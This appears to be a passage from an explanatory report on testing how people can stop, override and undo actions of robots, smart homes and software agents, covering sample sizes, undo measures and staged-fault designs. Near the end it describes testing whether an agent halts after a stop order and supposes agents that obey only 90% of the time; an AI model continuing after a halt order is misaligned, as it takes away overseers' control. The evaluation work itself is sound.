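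Tests of new products are often much smaller. *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy* cites American guidance that testing 15 people per group, or at least 25 users, should reveal 90–97% of usability problems. Tests of this size are good for finding problems such as people mistaking the stop button for a light. But if all 15 people succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

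Supporting a claim about wheelchair users requires a test with about 60 of them, which may be hard for a small company to arrange. Several manufacturers could share the cost by testing a common button, although each would still have to check that people can reach the button on its own robot.

Few designs will get 60 successes in a row in the staged-fault test, because some people won't notice the fault, so the aim is to estimate the intervention rate. If 19 out of 60 people stop the robot in time, the true rate could be from about 20% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 31% to 47%, a company would need roughly 150 people for each design.

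### Measuring undo

The intervention rate does not cover what happens after a harmful action is complete. To measure undo, a company could record what share of the action's effects can be reversed, how long undo stays available, and who can start it. These proposed measures draw on recent research into software agents.

The share of effects restored should include effects on other people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that undo should describe consequences as well as commands, because reverting a file on one computer does not withdraw a version already published. For the workshop with the wrong date, the results should list one effect restored (the schedule), one compensated (the room) and one that may remain (the client's travel). A score of "three out of three actions reversed" would be misleading.

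The test also has to check that other people's later work survives the undo, and it should cover more than one program. Waghmare and Sufi found that the same action can be reversible in one program and not in another. When they closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. All three lost text in an editor with formatting. A company should test undo with the software that people use.

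The time allowed for intervening should start when the affected person could reasonably have learned of the action. If an owner can cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it, but the client first reads about it after 20 hours, the client has four hours to object and get an answer. An average of the time left would hide the people who found out too late, so the company should also report how many there were.

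For each effect, the company should record whether the affected person can start the undo, has to ask the owner, or has no way to get the effect undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says a customer should not need access to an employee's agent controls to correct a record. The test should also record how many requests lead to a correction, because being able to ask is not enough if nobody answers.

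Needless undos matter as much as false stops. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives an example with 40 trial changes to a computer system, half of them harmful. An automatic rollback reverses 18 of the 20 harmful changes (90%) and wrongly reverses 2 of the 20 healthy ones (10%). Neither figure can be worked out from the overall rollback rate of 50%.

An undo can fail for reasons other than a flaw in the undo system. *UndoBench* (2026) compares each run that has a fault with an otherwise identical run that has none, to separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task at all. It distinguishes faults that occur before a change begins, partway through it, and after it has gone through but before the agent receives confirmation. The last kind is easy to overlook, but it can lead an agent to repeat a booking it thinks failed, and an undo that cancels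 only one booking then leaves the other in place.

People also need to understand what an undo will leave behind. The system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows a preview before a rollback and marks the effects it cannot automatically make up for. A company could show this preview to new users and ask them what will still be wrong after the rollback. If many answer "nothing", the preview is giving them false reassurance.

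### Different tests for robots, homes and agents

The staged-fault test works best for robots, because their faults are visible and the harm happens at a clear moment. It needs some changes for homes and software agents.

| System | What to stage | Measures of stopping or overriding | Measures of undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a public place | A harmless fault near a stranger | Intervention rate, stopping time, false stops, falls | Time until the robot is out of the way, compensation for damage |
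| Automated home | A bedroom that becomes too cold for a guest | Share of guests who warm the room without help, and how long it stays warm | Whether the owner's settings return after the guest leaves |
| Software agent | A message to a volunteer with a wrong date | Actions the agent takes after a stop, share of recipients who find a way to object | Share of effects restored, time allowed, who can start it |

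In the home test, the guest should have no app and no account. The researchers should check the room again in the morning, because an automation may have reversed the guest's change overnight. They should then repeat the test with the internet connection off. The room should never get unhealthily cold, and the guest should have a spare blanket.

Whether a software agent obeys a stop order and whether a bystander can send one are separate questions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gives a method for testing the first. An agent starts a harmless check of a server and, after its first or second command, receives an order to halt, either in the conversation or in the server's output. The agent passes only if it issues no further commands.

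To answer the second question, researchers could recruit people for a study of how they manage their calendars and have an agent email them the wrong date for an appointment. The researchers would record how many people noticed the mistake, found the contact page and got a correction before the appointment. If half the recipients sent a stop and the agent obeyed 90% of the time, 45% would stop it. If the agent always obeyed, that would rise only to 50%, so the company would do better to work on the contact page.
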